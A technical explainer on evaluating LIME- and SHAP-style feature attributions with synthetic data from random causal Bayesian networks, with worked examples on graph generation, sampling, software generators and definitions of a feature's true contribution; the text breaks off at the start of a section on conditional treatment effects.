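# Testing explainability methods on randomly generated Bayesian networks with known causal structure

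## Why test explanations on data from a Bayesian network?

An explainability method explains why a trained machine-learning model gave a particular output. For models that work on tabular data, such as loan records or patient files, the explanation is usually a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the prediction. These numbers are hard to check on real data because nobody knows the correct ones. Some researchers therefore use artificial data with a known causal structure. They generate a random causal network, draw data from it, train a classifier on the data, and compare explanations of the classifier with the network.

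### Two explainers, one prediction

Explainers, methods that explain a model's predictions, often contradict each other. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explainers at work. Of these, 21 had often run into conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One recalled a loan denial where a bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

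Krishna and colleagues also measured this conflict. They trained a neural network on seven facts about criminal defendants to reproduce the risk scores of COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, and ran six explainers on it. For 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers, the two rankings of the features correlated negatively for multiple defendants. When the researchers showed practitioners explanations from such pairs and asked which one they would rely on, 86% of the responses either gave an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or expressed not knowing what to do.

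Real data cannot show whether an explanation is correct. A bank's records, for example, contain applicants' features and loan outcomes, but not the correct contribution of each feature.

### How LIME and SHAP arrive at their numbers

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which approximates a complicated model by a linear one in the neighbourhood of a single input. To explain a prediction f(x), LIME makes many altered copies of x, runs the model on each, gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from x, and fits a linear model to the weighted results. Formally, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

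$$L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here L is the weighted squared gap between g and f over the altered copies, and π_x(z) = exp(−D(x,z)²/σ²) is the weight of a copy z at distance D from x. The term Ω penalises the complexity of g, in practice by capping the number of features with non-zero coefficients. These coefficients are the explanation. In the paper's illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and sneezing and headache get positive coefficients while the absence of fatigue gets a negative one. If f is highly nonlinear even close to x, there may be no linear model that describes it well.

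Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took another route with SHAP. They adapted the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Suppose the features of an input become known one at a time. Each new feature shifts the model's expected output, and the size of the shift depends on which features were known already. The Shapley value is a feature's average shift over all possible orders:

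$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

F is the set of all features, v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i.

A loan model might use two features, bankruptcy and income. For one applicant, the expected probability of denial is 0.20 with neither feature known, 0.50 with only bankruptcy known, 0.30 with only income known, and 0.90 with both known. If bankruptcy is revealed first, it adds 0.30 and income then adds 0.40. If income is revealed first, it adds 0.10 and bankruptcy then adds 0.60. Averaged over the two orders, bankruptcy adds 0.45 and income adds 0.25. These sum to 0.70, the difference between 0.20 and 0.90.

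Lundberg and Lee call this last property local accuracy. They proved that, among methods that split a prediction into a sum of feature effects, only the Shapley value combines it with two other reasonable properties. LIME's usual weights do not guarantee all three. But the proof assumes v(S) is already defined, and researchers have several ways to define the output when some features are "unknown". In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe this choice as often the most consequential one in a Shapley-based explanation.

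Shapley values and LIME can differ even for a linear model. Lundberg and Lee show that when features are independent, the Shapley value of feature i in a linear model is w_i(x_i − E[x_i]), its coefficient times the difference between its value and the average. If f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ and an applicant's x₁ equals the average, the Shapley value of x₁ is 0. LIME returns something close to the slope, 3, if it perturbs the raw numbers. Both results are valid, because the slope measures how much the output changes per unit of x₁, while the Shapley value measures how far this applicant's x₁ has moved the output from the average.

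*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) traces most of the disagreement among explainers to such differences in what they measure, rather than to differences in quality. Sarpong and Commey go further and argue that the question of which method is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which properties one prefers. A fair test therefore has to specify the quantity an explainer should recover and use data for which that quantity is computable.

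Many users want to know what would happen if a feature changed, which is a causal question. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attributions measure associations relative to some reference distribution, and that people make mistakes when they interpret them as causal, with high stakes in some fields. Checking whether an explanation identifies the right causes requires a model of those causes.

### Causal networks in brief

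The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. Three equations describe it:

- gas level = gas connected × gas knob
- flame = gas level × igniter
- meat cooked = flame × meat on

If we draw an arrow from each variable on the right of an equation to the variable on the left, we get a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a set of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. Gas level and igniter are the parents of flame. The knob is an ancestor of flame, because a directed path leads from the knob to flame. The knob is also a root, a variable with no parents.

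A structural causal model (SCM) has the same form with chance added. It computes each variable from its parents and a noise term, X_i = f_i(pa(X_i), U_i); a gust of wind could be the noise in the equation for the flame. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution for each variable given its parents in place of the equation, and the product of these distributions gives the probability of any full set of values:

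$$P(X_1, \dots, X_n) = \prod_i P(X_i \mid pa(X_i))$$

In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) discuss a job-training programme where motivated people are more likely to enrol and more likely to find work even without the training. A Bayesian network can represent the joint distribution of these variables as P(motivation) × P(enrolment | motivation) × P(employment | motivation, enrolment). The network is causal if its arrows also determine what interventions would do.

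Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside and leaving every other mechanism alone. Someone who pours kerosene on the grill and lights a low flame replaces the equation for flame with "flame = 1" and removes the arrows into it. The meat then comes out rare, but the knob doesn't move. Just seeing a low flame, by contrast, is evidence that somebody turned the knob down.

The lecture notes *Graphical modelling* give a numerical example of the difference. A quarter of students have a trait that, if they attend catch-up lectures, raises their chance of a good outcome from 1/2 to 3/4. If everyone is forced to attend, the probability of a good outcome is 9/16. Among students who choose to attend, it is higher, at 7/12, because a third of them have the trait.

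The graph also determines which variables can carry information about which others. There are three ways for a path to pass through a middle variable:

| Pattern | Example | Middle variable unknown | Middle variable known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, A → B → C | knob → gas level → flame | A and C dependent | A and C independent |
| Fork, A ← B → C | enrolment ← motivation → employment, if the programme itself has no effect | A and C dependent | A and C independent |
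| Collider, A → B ← C | rain → wet grass ← sprinkler | A and C independent | A and C dependent |

The collider is the surprising case. In the example from *Causal Inference Sequence Part II*, the sprinkler runs independently of the weather, so knowing only whether it is on doesn't help predict rain. But if the grass is wet and the sprinkler is off, it has probably rained.

A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no descendants in Z. If Z blocks every path between X and Y, it d-separates them, and X and Y are independent given Z. A network is faithful if the only independences in the data are those implied by d-separation.

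These rules identify the features worth having for a prediction. The Markov boundary of a target is the smallest set of features that makes all the others useless for predicting it. In a faithful network, it consists of the target's parents, its children, and the children's other parents. If the garden example is extended to clouds → rain → wet grass ← sprinkler, with another arrow from wet grass to muddy shoes, the Markov boundary of rain is clouds, wet grass and the sprinkler. Muddy shoes are excluded because they add no information about rain once the state of the grass is known.

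The sprinkler belongs to the boundary although it has no effect on rain. In a simplified example without clouds, it rains one day in five, and the grass is wet exactly when it has rained or the sprinkler has run. When the grass is wet, the probability of rain is 1 if the sprinkler is off and the base rate of 0.2 if it is on. A good classifier therefore has to use the sprinkler, but whether a good explanation should give it credit depends on what the explanation is for.

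### The test, step by step

A test on a random network usually runs as follows.

1. Draw a graph: choose a number of variables and place arrows between them at random, without forming a loop.
2. Draw its parameters, meaning a random probability table or a random equation with noise for each variable.
3. Sample data by ancestral sampling. Draw the roots first, then each child from its distribution given the parent values already drawn. One pass through the graph yields one row of the table.
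4. Pick one variable as the target and train a classifier to predict it from the others.
5. Run the explainers on the classifier's predictions.
6. Work out from the network which features matter, and by how much, and score each explanation against that.

The later steps also work on a ready-made network. *LaPLACE* (2023) drew 10,000 samples from ALARM, a Bayesian network for monitoring patients in intensive care, and compared explanations made from Markov boundaries with the top five features from each of LIME and SHAP. But one network provides only one set of causes, and an explainer may do well on it by luck. With a random generator, a researcher can repeat the test on hundreds of graphs and vary one property at a time, such as the number of arrows.

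Step 6 has a problem because the Bayesian network describes how the data were generated, while the explainer describes a classifier. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes what drives the target in the generating process (data truth) from what drives the trained model's output (model truth). It argues that explainers should be judged against model truth, even where the model relies on a spurious correlation. According to a catalogue of explanation tests from DFKI, a German AI research centre, tests based on data truth usually assume that a model that predicts accurately must be using the intended features. That assumption can fail. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) gives a case in which importance scores taken from a data generator disagree with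 the decision surface of a neural network trained on its data, so an explainer that described the neural network perfectly would score lower.

### Earlier synthetic data, and what a network adds

Researchers used synthetic tabular data with known explanations before they generated such data from causal networks. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trace the practice to Cortez and Embrechts, who computed labels from weighted functions of a few inputs and treated the weights as the true importances. In *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, Amiri, Weber and colleagues wrote what they call canonical equations for more realistic processes. Their Loan dataset describes 54 applicants by job, credit score and debt ratio, and applicants are accepted if the equation gives 32 or more. Their two larger datasets, Time (504,000 rows) and Distance (2.6 million rows), come from formulas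 for the energy households use in travel.

To get a ground truth in LIME's format, Amiri and colleagues ran LIME's last step, a local linear regression, on points from the true data instead of on LIME's altered copies. On Loan, with 25 samples per explanation, LIME put all three features in the right order about 18% of the time, compared with 17% for random ordering. But the ground truth is itself unreliable. LIME appeared to come closer to it with only five samples, which the researchers found was an artefact of the regression setting many of the "true" coefficients to zero. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object more generally that a ground truth tailored to LIME assumes LIME's procedure is correct.

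In *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020) used a copula to control how the features correlate. A copula is a function that specifies the dependence between variables separately from the distribution of each one. They drew the informative features, which determine the label, from the copula, then added redundant features, which are random linear combinations of the informative ones, and nuisance features, which are noise. To produce the labels, they applied a formula to the informative features and thresholded the result.

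When the label depended on x₁ alone, the SHAP values of x₁ exceeded those of x₂ by two orders of magnitude, as they should. A correlation of 0.5 between two informative features seemed to shrink the SHAP values, but the effect almost disappeared when Barr and colleagues gave the explainer uncorrelated data to compare against. Redundant features caused more trouble because they changed the SHAP values markedly, and summing the separate parts of the explanation did not recover the original values.

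Work of this kind continued with XAI-Bench, the library behind *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021), but according to DFKI's catalogue, the usual method for tabular data is still to sample some features and label them with a noise-free function. Among other differences, a causal network has arrows that specify which features affect which, so it defines what an intervention on x₁ would do to x₂. A copula can make x₁ and x₂ correlate, but it doesn't specify whether x₁ affects x₂, x₂ affects x₁, or something else affects both, which leaves the effect of an intervention undefined.

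A network also contains indirect causes, which are features that affect the target only through other features. With a labelling formula, a feature either appears in the formula or does not. The grill's knob, for example, affects how well the meat cooks only by changing the flame, so a classifier that already has the flame as an input gains nothing from the knob. An explainer that gives the knob zero importance may therefore describe the classifier correctly but miss the knob's effect on the meat.

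Finally, the inputs can include effects of the target, because the target can be anywhere in the network. When a formula computes the label from the features, none of them can be an effect of the label. Medical data contain many such effects. In the LIME illustration, sneezing and headache are evidence for flu because flu causes them, but making a healthy patient sneeze with pepper does not give the patient flu.

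## How is a random network built, and how is data drawn from it?

For binary variables, a simple generator looks like this:

```
repeat
    # graph
    order ← random permutation of the n variables
    for each pair (u, v) with u before v in order:
        add the arrow u → v with probability p

    # parameters
    for each variable v:
        for each combination c of values of v's parents:
            table[v][c] ← random number between 0 and 1    # P(v = 1 | c)

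    # data
    for row = 1 to N:
        for each variable v in order:
            c ← values of v's parents in this row
            value[v] ← 1 if random() < table[v][c], else 0
        save the row

    # target
    y ← randomly chosen variable
until y has a parent, and 30% to 70% of the rows have y = 1

remove the columns of any hidden variables
return rows, graph, tables, y
```

Every arrow runs from an earlier variable to a later one, so the graph cannot contain a loop. Each step can be done in other ways, some of which change what a test can detect.

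### Drawing the graph

The coin flips in the pseudocode produce an Erdős–Rényi graph, in which every pair of variables has the same chance of being joined by an arrow. The Python library graphical_models flips a coin for each pair of numbered variables, points any arrow from the lower number to the higher, and then shuffles the numbers. Users can set the probability p of an arrow directly or choose d, the expected number of neighbours (parents plus children) per variable, which gives p = d/(n − 1) for n variables. With ten variables and d = 2, p is 2/9 and the graph has ten arrows on average.

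Graphs this sparse are often disconnected. In the ten-variable case, each variable has a 10% chance of having no arrows, and a variable without arrows is useless as a target. In *Improving Efficiency and Accuracy of Causal Discovery Using a Hierarchical Wrapper*, Nisimov, Gurwicz and colleagues (2021) redrew each graph until it was connected.

Scale-free graphs have a few hubs with many neighbours. The usual method, Barabási–Albert growth, adds variables one at a time and links each to a fixed number of existing ones. The probability of choosing an existing variable is proportional to its number of neighbours. The resulting links have no direction, and graphical_models then directs them along a random order of the variables, so a hub can have many parents, many children or both. If the arrows always ran from older variables to newer ones, the hubs would mostly be causes.

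Growth with redirection also produces hubs. Each new variable points to an existing one chosen uniformly at random or, with probability r, to whatever the chosen variable points to. Suppose variable 2 points to variable 1, r is 0.5, and variable 3 is added. Variable 1 is chosen half the time, and when variable 2 is chosen, the arrow is redirected to variable 1 half the time, so variable 1 receives the arrow with probability 3/4. The result is always a tree, so no feature can affect the target by two routes. Reversing the arrows gives every variable at most one parent, so there are no colliders and cases like the sprinkler can't occur.

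R users have more choice because the randDAG function in the pcalg package offers eight graph models, including bipartite graphs and clusters joined by a few links, according to Quantargo's *Random DAG Generation*. The *pcalg_randdag* module in Benchpress, a platform for comparing structure-learning algorithms, adds a cap on the number of parents per node.

Choosing a random order of the variables and then flipping a fair coin for each possible edge makes some DAGs more likely than others. Among the 25 possible DAGs on three variables, the empty graph is compatible with all six orders, while A → B → C is compatible with only one, so the empty graph comes up six times as often as that chain.

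| Type of graph | Number of DAGs | Chance with random order and fair coins | Chance if all DAGs are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrows | 1 | 12.5% | 4% |
| One arrow | 6 | 37.5% | 24% |
| Chain | 6 | 12.5% | 24% |
| Fork | 3 | 12.5% | 12% |
| Collider | 3 | 12.5% | 12% |
| Arrow between every pair | 6 | 12.5% | 24% |

*Distributional Equivalence and Structure Learning for Bow-free Acyclic Path Diagrams* (2015) describes this bias towards symmetric graphs and avoids it with a Markov chain that moves randomly from graph to graph. For DAGs, each step picks two variables at random. If there is an arrow from the first to the second, the step deletes it. Otherwise, it adds one unless that would create a cycle. After enough steps, all DAGs are equally likely. According to *Boltzmann sampling and optimal exact-size sampling for directed acyclic graphs* (2026), which develops a newer alternative,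 the first algorithm of this type dates from 2001 and came out of work on information visualisation.

*Uniform random generation of large acyclic digraphs* (2012) uses counting instead. Of the 25 DAGs on three variables, 15 have one root, nine have two and one has three. The sampler draws the number of roots with these weights and sets the roots aside. It then continues with the remaining variables, adjusting the counts for the arrows they can receive from the roots.

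Uniform sampling is the right way to estimate how common a structure is among all DAGs. It is less suitable for testing explainers because almost all large DAGs are dense, with arrows between about half of all pairs of nodes. In such a graph, nearly every feature is in the target's Markov boundary. The Markov chain can at least be restricted to graphs with a limited number of parents per node.

### Drawing the parameters

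A small network will serve as an example from here on. It has five binary variables and the graph A → M ← B, M → Y → C. The roots have P(A=1) = 0.3 and P(B=1) = 0.5. The other probabilities are:

| Variable | Parent values | Probability of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| M | A=0, B=0 | 0.1 |
| M | A=0, B=1 | 0.5 |
| M | A=1, B=0 | 0.6 |
| M | A=1, B=1 | 0.9 |
| Y | M=0 | 0.2 |
| Y | M=1 | 0.8 |
| C | Y=0 | 0.1 |
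| C | Y=1 | 0.7 |

**Probability tables.** A generator can draw each row of such a table from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to 1. Its symmetric form has the density

$$p(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K) \propto \prod_{k=1}^{K} \theta_k^{\alpha - 1}$$

where K is the number of values the variable can take. With α = 1, the default in graphical_models, all lists are equally likely, so a binary variable's probability of being 1 is uniform between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, most probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and the variable almost obeys a fixed rule. With α = 10 they cluster around 0.5, and the parents hardly matter.

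Small differences in how the probability tables are filled affect how strongly the variables depend on each other. aGrUM, a C++ library for Bayesian networks, fills a table with random entries and then rescales them to sum to 1. If the entries are drawn uniformly, two-thirds of a binary variable's probabilities fall between 0.25 and 0.75, compared with half under a Dirichlet distribution with α = 1, so the dependencies are weaker on average.

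**Linear weights with noise.** For continuous variables the standard choice is

$$X_i = \sum_{j \in pa(i)} w_{ji} X_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Generators usually keep the weights away from zero, since an arrow with a weight of 0.001 would be hard to detect in the data. Nisimov and colleagues drew weights between 0.1 and 1 and used standard normal noise. The function in pcalg's *Generate a Gaussian Causal Model Randomly* uses the same range for the weights' absolute values but allows negative weights by default, and it draws noise variances between 0.5 and 1. In graphical_models, the weights have absolute values from 0.25 to 1 and random signs.

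When weights have random signs, the effects along different paths can cancel. If X affects Y directly with weight 0.5 and also through Z with weights 1 and −0.5, the total effect of X on Y is zero although both paths are real. Exact cancellation has probability zero when the weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, but near-cancellation happens, and with limited data it looks the same as exact cancellation.

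Linear models also accumulate variance. In a chain with weights of 1 and noise variances of 1, the variables have variances 1, 2, 3 and so on, an artefact that can give away the causal order. One of the functions in graphical_models prevents this by rescaling:

$$X_i = \sqrt{R^2}\,\frac{s_i}{\mathrm{sd}(s_i)} + \sqrt{1 - R^2}\,\frac{\varepsilon_i}{\mathrm{sd}(\varepsilon_i)}$$

Here s_i is the parents' combined contribution, and R² is the share of the variable's variance that s_i explains, which is one half by default. Every variable then has a variance of about 1.

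The function need not be linear. In *A Causal Foundation Model for Structure and Outcome Prediction*, Zhu, Mansoldo and colleagues (2026) generate networks to train a model that predicts causal structure and the results of interventions. For each variable, they pick a random function, such as a sine, a stabilised square or a small neural network, and let noise enter before the function, after it or both.

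**A sigmoid of the parents.** A binary variable can have a weighted sum too, if the generator converts the sum into a probability:

$$P(X_i = 1 \mid pa(i)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_i + \sum_j w_{ji} x_j)}}$$

With k binary parents, a sigmoid needs k + 1 numbers and a full table needs 2^k, but the sigmoid can represent fewer rules. M's table almost fits a sigmoid. With b = −2.20 and weights of 2.60 for A and 2.20 for B, the formula reproduces the first three rows and gives 0.93 for the fourth, where the table has 0.9. A random table can also represent a variable that is usually 1 only when exactly one of its two parents is 1, which no sigmoid can do.

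### Drawing the rows

Max Henrion introduced ancestral sampling for Bayesian networks in the 1980s under the name logic sampling. For a binary variable, the generator looks up the probability of 1 given the parents' values, and writes 1 if a fresh random number between 0 and 1 falls below it. Here is one row of the example:

| Variable | Parent values | Probability of 1 | Random number | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
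| A | none | 0.3 | 0.62 | 0 |
| B | none | 0.5 | 0.21 | 1 |
| M | A=0, B=1 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 1 |
| Y | M=1 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 1 |
| C | Y=1 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0 |

The probability of this row is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.042, so a dataset of 10,000 rows should contain about 420 copies of it.

One can work out the overall frequencies in the same order:

$$P(M{=}1) = 0.35(0.1) + 0.35(0.5) + 0.15(0.6) + 0.15(0.9) = 0.435$$

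$$P(Y{=}1) = 0.435(0.8) + 0.565(0.2) = 0.461$$

If Y is the target, its Markov boundary is M and C. A classifier that uses the true probabilities predicts Y = 1 unless M and C are both 0. Its accuracy is 83.4%, the highest possible on this network, compared with 53.9% for always predicting 0.

Henrion estimated probabilities given some evidence by running the network forward many times and discarding the runs that contradicted the evidence. The sampler in pyAgrum's *Generation of database*, part of aGrUM's Python interface, can also keep only the rows that match given values. In the example, requiring A = B = 1 keeps 15% of the rows, and requiring M = 1 with A = B = 0 keeps 3.5%. With very rare evidence, sampling may never finish, so pyAgrum stops after 600 seconds by default and may return fewer rows than requested, or none.

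The same loop can simulate an intervention. To force M to 1, the generator skips M's table, writes 1 in every row and draws the later variables as usual.

### Choosing the target, hiding variables and discarding draws

A target picked at random is often a root, in which case no feature causes it. In an Erdős–Rényi graph the expected share of roots is

$$\frac{1 - (1-p)^n}{np}$$

In a random network of ten variables with two neighbours each on average, a randomly chosen target has a 41% chance of having no causes in the network. A test of whether explainers find causes has to exclude these targets or count them separately. Zhu and colleagues need a treatment as well as a target, and they favour pairs in which the treatment is an ancestor of the target.

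Some generators always choose a target without children, which would be C in the five-node network. Such a target has no effects among the features, so the test cannot show whether an explainer assigns importance to the target's effects. Y is a more useful target because it has a direct cause (M), two indirect causes (A and B) and an effect (C).

To hide a variable, a researcher generates it as usual and then deletes its column. If M is hidden, Y's Markov boundary becomes A, B and C, so A and B go from useless to necessary for predicting Y. The best possible accuracy falls only slightly, from 83.4% to 80.8%, so a researcher who looked at accuracy alone could easily miss the change. Hiding a common cause of two variables leaves them correlated even if neither affects the other. graphical_models has a function that adds common causes, which point to all other variables by default. Zhu and colleagues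 hide a random subset of variables but never the treatment or the target.

Random tables can also produce a target that is nearly always 0, which leaves a classifier little to learn. One remedy is to discard the network and draw another. With limits of 30% and 70% on the probability that the target is 1, the example passes at 46.1%. But the limits change the mix of networks, because a root with a uniformly drawn probability falls outside them 60% of the time. Zhu and colleagues make their treatment binary by cutting a continuous variable at a threshold, chosen to give a random class balance. They also discard trivial draws, such as those where every row has the same treatment.

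Discarding whole networks is better than discarding individual rows. If a researcher deletes rows with Y = 0 until the classes are equal, A and B become dependent in the remaining rows, because this selects on Y, a descendant of the collider M. The data then no longer follow the network that is supposed to supply the ground truth.

### Four documented generators

pyAgrum's *Random generation of Bayesian network* documents randomBN, a function that by default returns five binary variables and 1.2 arrows per variable, which makes six arrows. It names the variables in causal order, so a careful tester shuffles the columns. aGrUM contains more than one way to draw the graph. The code in aGrUM's *simpleBayesNetGenerator_tpl.h* flips coins along a fixed order and then adds arrows until it reaches the requested number. Since it never removes any, it can overshoot. Another, documented in aGrUM's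 *gum::MCBayesNetGenerator* class reference, starts from a random tree and adds and removes arrows while keeping the graph connected.

The BayesNetGenerator class in Weka, a Java machine-learning toolkit, produces a connected network of n variables that all have the same number of values. The network can have anywhere from n − 1 arrows to one for every pair of variables. A related tool, *Class BayesNet*, generates data for classification tasks. Its defaults are 10 attributes, 20 arrows and 100 examples, which is very few examples for a network that dense.

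bn_testing is a Python package for testing algorithms that learn networks from data. It generates continuous variables from linear or polynomial functions with additive noise, can hide variables, and can estimate the average causal effect of one variable on another by simulation. It can also measure how far the variances give away the causal order, and divide each column by its standard deviation. For a classification test, the user has to turn one column into classes. Its quick-start example has 100 variables and p = 0.01. If each pair gets an arrow with that probability, about 37 of the 100 variables have no arrows.

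DoWhy, a Python library for causal inference, can generate data from a random graph with the function dataset_from_random_graph. The function starts with a tree, then picks a pair of variables ten times, each time adding an arrow between them or deleting the existing one. Each child variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus noise, and the outcome is a variable without children.

In version 0.9.1, however, this function is unsafe for testing explainers. It ignores the edge probability and random seed passed to it and always starts from seed 100, so repeated calls may return the same network. Worse, when a variable with parents is binary, the code draws its values from fresh noise instead of using the parents, so the graph shows dependencies that are absent from the data. A binary outcome, which most classification tests need, is therefore independent of every feature. An explainer that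 correctly gave all features zero importance would look wrong when compared with the graph.

DoWhy's linear_dataset is a better source of ground truth. Its graph follows a fixed template of treatments, common causes and other roles, and it returns the average treatment effect along with the data.

| Generator | Graph | Variables | Built-in causal effect | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
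| pyAgrum randomBN | Set number of arrows per variable | Discrete | No | Column names follow the causal order |
| Weka BayesNetGenerator | Connected, set number of arrows | Discrete, equal numbers of values | No | How it draws the tables |
| bn_testing | Erdős–Rényi or scale-free | Continuous | Yes, by simulation | Isolated variables at low p |
| DoWhy dataset_from_random_graph | Tree with random changes | Mixed | No | Binary variables ignore their parents (0.9.1) |

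### What makes a test harder

**Edge density.** The coin flips of an Erdős–Rényi graph imply the following averages for ten variables, one of which is the target:

| Neighbours per variable | Arrows | Share of roots | Features in the target's Markov boundary, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 41% | 2.8 |
| 4 | 20 | 22% | 5.9 |
| 6 | 30 | 15% | 7.8 |

A denser graph makes the features harder to rank, because more of them matter and they correlate more, but it makes it easier to pick out features that matter at all. With six neighbours, an explainer that named features at random would be right 87% of the time, compared with 32% for two neighbours. Scores from graphs of different density are therefore hard to compare unless the tester also reports the score for random guessing.

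Effects usually weaken along a path. In the five-node network, changing A from 0 to 1 raises the probability of M = 1 by 0.45, of Y = 1 by 0.27 and of C = 1 by 0.16. Detecting distant causes therefore takes more data, and these causes also tend to be redundant for the classifier.

More noise lowers the accuracy a classifier can reach, and it can also change which features a good classifier uses. Suppose the rule that generates Y from M becomes noisier, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 instead of 0.2 and 0.8. The best possible accuracy drops only from 83.4% to 80.3%, but the best yes-or-no prediction now copies C, an effect of Y, and no longer depends on M, a cause of Y.

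If the noise were removed and Y always equaled M, C would add no information about Y once M was known, even though C is Y's child. The network would no longer be faithful, and the usual rule for finding the Markov boundary from the graph would fail.

**Number of parents.** A variable with ten binary parents has a table of 1,024 rows, and many of those combinations appear only a few times in a dataset of 10,000 samples. Each parent's average effect also shrinks as parents are added, because independent random entries tend to cancel out. If the entries are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and the other parents are 0 or 1 equally often, the typical size of that effect falls from 0.41 with one parent to 0.10 with five. The remaining influence is mostly interaction, where a parent raises the probability in some combinations and lowers it in others. A linear approximation like LIME's has trouble capturing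 such interactions.

In linear models, by contrast, extra parents make a variable more predictable. With weights between 0.25 and 1, independent parents of variance 1 and noise of variance 1, a single parent explains about 30% of a variable's variance and five parents explain about 69%. An experiment that adds parents without rescaling the noise therefore changes both the number of parents and the predictability. Fixing R², which graphical_models allows, keeps predictability constant as parents are added.

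## What is a feature's true contribution?

"True contribution" has several definitions that rank the features differently, even though every probability in a generated network can be calculated. The five-node network from the previous section (A → M ← B, M → Y → C, with Y as the target) is small enough to work through each definition by hand. For definitions that apply to a single prediction, the example is the row where A, B, M and C all equal 1.

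### Which features count at all?

The simplest ground truth is a list of features. A network supplies at least three:

- the parents of the target, pa(Y) = {M}
- its ancestors, an(Y) = {A, B, M}
- its Markov boundary, pa(Y) ∪ ch(Y) ∪ pa(ch(Y)) without Y itself, where ch(Y) are the children of Y. Here it is {M, C}.

An explainer that picks M and C gets a perfect score against the Markov boundary. The same explanation has one false positive, C, when scored against the ancestors, and it misses A and B.

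*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines five main senses in which a feature can be irrelevant. In the table, I is mutual information, which is zero exactly when two variables are independent, and X₋ⱼ stands for all features except Xⱼ.

| Sense | Xⱼ is irrelevant if | Relevant features in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal statistical | I(Xⱼ; Y) = 0 | A, B, M, C |
| Conditional statistical | I(Xⱼ; Y \| X₋ⱼ) = 0 | M, C |
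| Risk-based | the lowest achievable loss is the same without Xⱼ | M, C |
| Functional | the model's output never changes with Xⱼ | M, C, for an ideal classifier |
| Causal | P(Y \| do(Xⱼ = x)) is the same for every x | A, B, M |

The notation do(Xⱼ = x) means an intervention that sets Xⱼ to x.

The risk-based sense also measures how much each feature contributes. Hiding M, the target's only direct cause, lowers the best possible accuracy from 83.4% to 80.8%, and hiding C, an effect of the target, lowers it to 80.0%. By this measure, C matters slightly more than M.

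Some of these senses coincide under extra assumptions. Raskutti and colleagues show that the marginal and causal senses agree when something like a coin flip assigns a feature's value. This condition holds for A and B but not for C. A and B are roots with no hidden common causes, so any dependence between them and Y must come from their effect on Y.

Even a parent can be irrelevant in some senses. Suppose Y is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads (the XOR function). Each coin is independent of Y, and forcing one coin to heads leaves the probability of Y = 1 at one half, so both coins are irrelevant in the marginal and causal senses. But both are parents of Y, and together they determine it.

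Raskutti and colleagues conclude that researchers should benchmark methods against one another only if the methods target the same notion of irrelevance. They do not try to find a universally correct definition.

### How much would the target change?

In a linear network, one possible measure of a feature's contribution is its structural coefficient, the weight w on the arrow from the feature to the target. This is how much the target changes when the feature increases by one unit and the target's other parents stay fixed. A feature without an arrow to the target has a coefficient of zero.

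The total causal effect lets the other variables respond. In a linear network it is the sum, over all directed paths from the feature to the target, of the product of the weights along each path:

$$\tau_{i} = \sum_{\text{paths } i \to \cdots \to Y} \;\; \prod_{\text{arrows } u \to v \text{ on the path}} w_{uv}$$

If W is the matrix of all weights, (I − W)⁻¹ contains these sums for every pair of variables. In the earlier example of cancelling paths, the structural coefficient of X is 0.5, but its total effect is 0.5 + 1 × (−0.5) = 0. A tester will expect an explainer to highlight X if they treat the coefficient as the truth, but not if they use the total effect.

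A network of probability tables usually has no single coefficient per arrow. In the example, A raises the probability of M = 1 by 0.5 when B is 0 and by 0.4 when B is 1. The total effect is still well defined, because it only compares two interventions:

$$\tau_i = P(Y{=}1 \mid do(X_i{=}1)) - P(Y{=}1 \mid do(X_i{=}0))$$

| Feature | P(Y=1) after setting it to 1 | P(Y=1) after setting it to 0 | Total effect |
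|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.650 | 0.380 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.572 | 0.350 | 0.222 |
| M | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.461 | 0.461 | 0 |

Multiplying the effects along the path also works here. A affects Y only through M, so its effect on Y is its effect on M (0.45) times M's effect on Y (0.6), which is 0.27. This shortcut can fail when several paths meet in a table where the parents interact. The safe method is to run the generator twice, once for each intervention, and subtract the results.

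Changing C would not affect Y, yet C has a stronger association with Y than any other feature. The probability of Y = 1 is 0.857 among rows with C = 1 and 0.222 among rows with C = 0, a difference of 0.635.

A total effect is an average over the population, but explanations usually concern one person or one row. The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) restricts the average to cases with particular values z of some background variables Z:

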